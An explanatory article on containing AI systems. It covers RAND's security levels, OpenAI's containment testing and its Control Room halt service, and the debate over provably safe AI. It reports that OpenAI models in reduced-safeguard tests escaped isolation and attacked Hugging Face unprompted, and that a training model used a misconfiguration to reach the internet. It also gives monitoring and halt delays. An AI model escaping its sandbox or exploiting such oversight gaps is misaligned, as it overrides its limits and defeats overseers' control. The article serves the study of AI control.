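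| 5 | The most capable state agencies, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers in the fifth grade are about as close as practical security comes to an arbitrarily capable adversary. They can also bribe or threaten staff, break into buildings and tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND's proposed defense relies heavily on isolation. The weights would stay on networks cut off from outside networks, in hardware that can use them without releasing them. Physical devices would limit how much data can leave.

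Like limits on covert channels, the last measure protects large secrets but not small ones. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only link out carries 10 kilobytes a second, copying them takes more than three years, however skilled the thief. That link can carry about 1,700 English words a second, which is enough for a research group but not for a company that serves millions of customers.

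RAND thought no AI company could reach level 5 with the means available in 2024. It expected this to take years of development and help from national security agencies, and it urged companies to start early. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since been working on designs for that level. Level 5 aims only to stop most attacks of the highest grade, and it is based on expert judgment about what state agencies can do, without any proof.

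RAND's grades may also need revising. They describe attackers by people, time and money because skill was scarce and expensive in 2024. The median run against Zero Energy cost less than an amateur's budget. The runs had advantages an amateur would lack, but if such skill becomes cheap, a network that could once stop an attacker with $10,000 may not stop one with $200.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

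In July 2026, during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and rebuilt its networks so that, according to SecurityWeek, one compromised job could not by itself open a path to the internet.

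Even so, on September 20 another model, a research model in training, used a mistake in a network setting to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a report in Russian. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. It also has teams of its strongest models constantly try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. OpenAI writes that the July incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone", so a second model watches each model in training and can call for a halt.

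The halt goes through a central service called Control Room:

1. Each research job has its own identifier.
2. Before the software that runs a model produces any output, it asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
3. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses.
4. If Control Room itself breaks down, or an attacker disables it, the software refuses every request until the service returns.

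A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission for a short time and doesn't check again until it expires. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Like a sound program checker, the fourth rule sometimes stops harmless work, in this case so that a fault in the service can't let a stopped job continue.

The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitoring system decides to halt the job, and noticing the problem takes longer. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reading it 3 minutes later. A model with a one-megabyte-per-second connection could send about a gigabyte in those 18 minutes and another 35 megabytes during the halt.

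OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. The alert came about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the system, and models in a recording can't change their behavior to avoid a new monitor.

These figures are measurements, and OpenAI doesn't present them as proof. It also asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings surprises. Aircraft designers know roughly what weather to expect, but OpenAI has to repeat its containment tests whenever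 it trains a stronger model, because the tests show what its current models can do.

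## Whether cryptography and verification are good models for containing AI

A proof stays valid however much attackers improve, unlike the results of OpenAI's containment tests. Some researchers therefore want to base AI safety on proofs, as cryptographers and the developers of seL4 have done for security. But cryptography and software verification succeeded under conditions that a useful AI system often doesn't meet.

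### The case for provable safety

The most ambitious proposal is *Provably safe systems* (2023), in which the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that however intelligent an AI system becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

Under their plan, an AI system that wrote a program would also have to supply a proof that the program meets a specification chosen by people, and computers would run only programs with valid proofs. People would have to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the AI system or its program. Secure devices would control access to dangerous machines by making the same check. If a terrorist group tried to make and spread a virus, these checks would apply to the AI that designs molecules, the chips in the data center, the DNA synthesizer and the drones.

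Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about large neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy. Instead, they would use a network to discover a method and then translate it into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool extracted its method as a Python program. They could then prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers the network wasn't trained on.

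The two also argue that there is no alternative. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. They reason that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find that way.

The theorem supports a weaker claim, that defenders can't rule out an attack if security doesn't follow from their assumptions. Suppose an engineer assumes only that a vault door is made of steel. Nobody can prove from this that the door will resist a certain drill, because some steel doors won't. But this door may be thick enough, and the assumption leaves out its thickness. A proof from fuller assumptions would help only if they were true of the real door.

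### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general design. Their 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
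- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir that overflows at 100 units. The level is now 80, and the specification requires that it never pass 100. Rivers add between 0 and 5 units an hour, according to the world model. If the system proposes keeping the gate shut for three hours, the verifier accepts, because the level would reach 95 at most. It would reject a plan to keep the gate shut for five hours, because the level could reach 105. The verifier doesn't need to know how the system chose its plan, so the system's intelligence makes no difference to the check.

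The model has to allow for everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to forecast the rain. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The verifier can treat an imprecise gauge the same way. If the gauge reads 80 and may be off by 2, the verifier assumes the level is 82.

The world model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If rain has a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of exceeding the model's limit, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.8 percent for a day but only 42 percent for a year.

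The specification can be wrong too. Because it mentions only the reservoir's level, the system could obey it and still open the gate and flood the farms downstream. An engineer can add a limit on the flow, but the system could then leave the town without water in August. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. They also consider requiring a system never to give advice that it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read an AI system's beliefs.

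They therefore grade each part of the design. The lowest grades of world model include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and the higher ones include models that experts have fully audited. (People often use the term differently, as Zou (2026) does in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, where it means an AI system's own internal representation of its surroundings.) The highest grade of specification would encode everything people want in every situation, which nobody knows how to write.

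### What became of the British program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, put £59 million into a program based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. The program aimed to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each output before it takes effect.

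In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had canceled the part of the program that would have trained specialized AI systems. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary models would soon be able to do the work. The program moved £18 million to its verification tools.

The gatekeeper plan also changed. According to ARIA's web page for the program, *Safeguarded AI*, the rapid progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped its next funding round for applications that combine software with physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.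 One of Dalrymple's ideas for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

Tegmark and Omohundro were right that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce, as the work on xv6 and Signal showed. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA moved away from physical systems because of urgency, so its decision doesn't show that they are too hard to model. But the program will test the idea on physical systems less than it had planned.

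### Biology and other things that are hard to model

The best-known critique, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40 percent.

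Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, specially simplified cell for 20 minutes.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had not proposed software that predicts which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making any others. Proving that the gatekeeper works is much easier, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. It is also a smaller claim than the one in their paper, where AI systems would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans". The proof would show that the machine follows the list, but the board would still have to decide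 what belongs on it and whether someone could join allowed pieces into something dangerous.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a way to prove that a virus can't enter human cells. Scientists could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Like a type checker, this test would reject some harmless things, including useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that it is beyond current abilities. It also wouldn't cover substances that cause harm without infection, such as poisons.

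Dickson also wrote that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules. Omohundro answered that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models. But these laws aren't enough to predict what happens to a particular person. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

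Collecting such facts takes a lot of work. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann replies that a model doesn't need exact data if it allows for uncertainty, as with the reservoir's gauge.

That works for the reservoir because the error stays small. A reading that is 2 units off now will make the forecast 2 units off in five hours. If the error doubled every hour, it would be 64 units by then, and the verifier would have to reject nearly every plan. Errors grow more like this in weather forecasts and in many situations that depend on what individual people do. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots.

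Ammann also wants to use verification with AI systems that could manipulate the people who talk to them. The verifier would have to prove both that an answer is correct and that no other correct answer exists. The system's only choice would then be whether to answer, which gives it one bit of influence. For example, a number has only one set of prime factors, so a system that lists them in order can't hide a message in them. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how much economically valuable work is like this. The share is probably small, since a business plan or a medical treatment rarely has a single correct version.

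### Proofs about machines that an attacker can touch

A proof about a synthesizer covers only its design. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the design, with no hidden back door or faulty transistor. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine that runs it. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need continual inspections.

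Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices with sensors for heat, radiation, pressure and other signs of tampering. If a sensor detects an attack, the device erases its cryptographic keys. They admit that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any hardware, and that attackers could trigger the erasure to disable machines.

They would like a proof that the sensors detect "every physically possible attack". That would require a complete list of the ways to attack a chip, and Spectre was missing from such lists for years. In later replies to critics, Omohundro more modestly wrote that designers should model the device and prove it secure against a stated class of attackers. This would go beyond today's common practice, as he noted, but it gives up the claim to cover every adversary.

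Erasing keys also works better for some devices than for others. A stolen device that holds only encrypted data is useless without its key, but a thief who steals a DNA synthesizer might be able to replace its control chip and use the machine without the key.

### How far the comparison with cryptography holds

A Wegman-Carter message tag can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power because several conditions hold, and a contained AI system may not meet them.

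Cryptography clearly defines what counts as a win for the attacker. A forger wins if the receiver accepts a message that the sender never tagged, and anyone who has the records can tell whether that happened. People can define some containment failures just as clearly, such as a door opening or a payment above $500, but they have no such definition for "the system harmed someone".

In cryptography, a forger has a narrow interface because it can only submit messages with tags. But an AI assistant that reads email, browses the web and writes code can affect the world through everyone who deals with it.

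Nothing the forger has learned reveals anything about the key, because the key is random. Operators can likewise keep passwords and signing keys from an AI system so that it can't forge their approval. But the system may still learn from public text how to persuade people, or find flaws in the software around it by reading the code, and random secrets don't protect against either.

Cryptography can give defenders a large margin over attackers. Changing AES from 128-bit to 256-bit keys means 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, or about 40 percent more work, and it squares the number of possible keys. Nobody knows how to get a similar gain from human supervision. Doubling the number of people who review an AI system's work doesn't square the effort needed to deceive them.

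Containing an AI differs from cryptography because the AI's owners want its work, so they can't ignore everything it sends the way Alice and Bob can ignore Eve. Even answers that the owners receive through a very narrow channel influence them.

| Condition | Message tag | AI that only finds proofs | AI assistant with email and web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is clearly defined | Yes | Yes: the checker accepts a false theorem | Only for some failures |
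| The interface is narrow | Yes | Yes, if people see only "valid" or "invalid" | No |
| The adversary lacks a secret | The key | Not needed | Only passwords and signing keys |
| The margin is large | About 1 chance in 2.3 quintillion per try | No chance, unless the checker has a flaw the AI can find | No known way to get one |
| The defender can do without the adversary | Yes | No, but checking its work is cheap | No, and checking its work is often hard |

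Cryptography and verification are good models for containing an AI system that only finds proofs. They fit less well as people give the system more ways to act and ask it for work that is harder to check, which is where most of the commercial value lies. Even ordinary cryptography is less certain against AI, since AI models have already found attacks that specialists missed, as they did with HAWK.

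### How far the comparison with verified software holds

The proofs about seL4 cover every request that a program could make, so they need a model of the processor but almost no model of the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues give their highest grade to specifications that hold in every possible world, and they distinguish properties of a system's outputs from properties of outcomes. Proving an outcome, such as that nobody gets hurt, requires a world model, while "the server never reads outside the record" concerns only what the server does.

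The difference is large even when everything involved is software. An engineer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but would also need the code of someone else's database to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in it.

Verified programs are also small, and programmers usually write them with a proof in mind. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Omohundro agrees that proofs about large language models are probably impractical. He would put the gatekeeper, a small verified program, between the model and the world, and have the model supply a proof with each action.

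This makes the program that needs verifying small again, but the gatekeeper still depends on a world model and a specification. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Moving it can be worthwhile, because people can't read billions of parameters, but in the Signal project they could review the 26,000 lines that state what the proofs mean. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes people write them down. For an open-ended assistant, though, the world model would have to cover nearly everything people do, and writing it may be no easier than solving the original problem.

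Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI companies would accept the restrictions. He expects machine learning to outperform ordinary verified software at the tasks machine learning does best. People can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replied that AI systems could accept formal statements of problems and return solutions with proofs, and that they could solve any problem people want solved this way. That would work only for problems that someone can state formally.

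### Perpetual safety

Yampolskiy doubts that any success would last. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers might control the next few models, but they would have to keep succeeding as AI systems improved, changed themselves and met hostile people.

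Tegmark and Omohundro use the same comparison for the opposite purpose. They write that their hardware could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could operate a perpetual motion machine. Neither comparison is exact. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, but no known law requires every safety system to fail eventually, and no law of physics stops a damaged chip from running a forbidden program.

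Arithmetic makes Yampolskiy's point easier to judge. If the chance of disaster is one in a million each day, the chance of avoiding it for a century, or 36,525 days, is 0.999999 to the power 36,525, which is about 96.4 percent. The chance of disaster is therefore about 3.6 percent over a century, and it rises to about 97 percent over 10,000 years. With any constant daily risk, however small, the chance of disaster approaches certainty over time.

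A constant risk is only one possibility:

| Daily risk, starting at one in a million | Chance of disaster within a century | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 3.6% | 97% after 10,000 years |
| Halves every ten years | 0.7% | Never exceeds 0.73% |
| Falls to 1/n of its starting value in year n | 0.2% | 0.5% after a million years, though it eventually approaches certainty |
| Doubles every year | Almost certain | Already passes 50% in the eleventh year |

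Permanent safety is mathematically possible if the risk falls fast enough for its total over time to stay limited. The risk might fall as people repair flaws and replace old software with verified software, but it might rise as AI systems become more capable and more numerous. If a million copies of a system each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing each day, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one fails on the first day.

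The 3.6 percent figure assumes that nobody can recover from a failure. If people could recover from nine failures in ten, the chance of a lasting disaster within a century would fall to about 0.4 percent. The figure also assumes that each day's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that a system has a 50 percent chance of being completely safe and a 50 percent chance of containing a flaw that causes disaster with a probability of two in a million each day. The average risk on the first day is still one in a million, but the chance of disaster never exceeds 50 percent, however long the system runs.

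Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, which avoids having to prove it safe forever. They would then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This gives people regular chances to correct the world model, although the risks from each period still add up.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". New physics rarely changes what happens under everyday conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose a specification that keeps a system within conditions where current theories are accurate. Ammann, however, limits the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone, so it doesn't defend against an arbitrarily capable adversary.

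### Security before the design

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that designers have to think about security before they design a system. In two dialogues published in 2017, he distinguished "ordinary paranoia" from the security mindset, a term Bruce Schneier had made popular. A designer with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and adds a defense against each. For instance, a designer who fears that a thief will steal the file of users' passwords encrypts the file, and then has to hide the key.

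A designer with the security mindset tries to remove the assumption that the password file stays secret, instead of adding defenses to protect it. The system can apply a one-way function to each password and store only the result. When someone logs in, it applies the function to the password they enter and compares the result with the stored one. A thief who steals the file still has to guess the passwords, which is infeasible if they are long and random.

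Yudkowsky concluded that a company can't build a product first and hire an expert to add security later, because the dangerous assumptions are already part of the design. Some of the history of verified systems supports him. The designers of seL4 planned from the start to make the kernel verifiable, while the engineers who dealt with Spectre had to work around processors already in use and couldn't close every leak. Omohundro similarly argues that the theorem that no checker can judge every program doesn't stop designers from choosing programs they can verify.

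The Wi-Fi flaw of 2017 is evidence on the other side, since manufacturers repaired it with a software update and researchers then proved the new version secure. Late repairs can work if people survive the failure and learn about it. Yudkowsky worries that a failure with a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to make the repair.

AI companies mostly work in the order he warns against, first training a large network whose inner workings they don't understand and then surrounding it with monitors, filters and sandboxes. But his argument doesn't show that a better design exists. Designers could protect the password file because they already had one-way functions. Nobody has found anything comparable that would let people use an AI system's open-ended advice without depending on its honesty.

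### Narrow proofs and imperfect layers

Several people in this dispute favor combining a few narrow proofs with other defenses. Hatfield-Dodds, despite the title of his talk, calls verification an important part of a portfolio. Ammann also wants a portfolio. Dickson expects verified software to be useful in power plants and water treatment.

The reservoir shows how such a combination works. Suppose it also has a simple backup controller that opens the gate fully. This drains 8 units an hour, and rivers add at most 5, so the level falls. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup controller could still prevent an overflow an hour from now, rather than approve the AI system's whole plan. If the gauge shows 93, the true level is at most 95, and another hour with the gate shut brings it to at most 100. The verifier can therefore allow the AI system another hour whenever the reading is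 93 or less. Ammann describes a general version of this method, in which a cautious controller is always ready to take over from an advanced one.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supported monitoring such systems while they run, but thought it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The guarantee depends on the world model, however, and a monitor can check whether the model still holds. For example, if a storm brings 12 units of water an hour, the proof no longer applies. A monitor can detect this and open the gate, but the level will still rise by 4 units an hour. People then have five hours to act before it reaches 100 if it starts at 80, but only 75 minutes if it starts at 95.

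Proofs can also make the remaining defenses easier to run. Suppose an AI system could escape in ten ways and its operators can watch only two of them closely. If proofs rule out eight, the operators can watch the other two. But if nobody watches those two, the proofs achieve much less, because a capable system will use one of them.

How well this combination protects therefore depends on the adversary. If operators know roughly what the system can do and can recover from its failures, imperfect layers may reduce the risk to a tolerable level. If the system is arbitrarily capable, operators have to assume that every unproved layer will fail, and can rely only on the proved limits, such as a maximum payment or a list of allowed DNA sequences, and on the hardware that enforces them.

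ARIA's move to cybersecurity uses narrow proofs differently, to protect the systems an AI might attack. A verified firewall at a water plant blocks forbidden connections wherever the attacking model is running, even if it is a copy on someone's home computer that a gatekeeper in a company's data center can't control.
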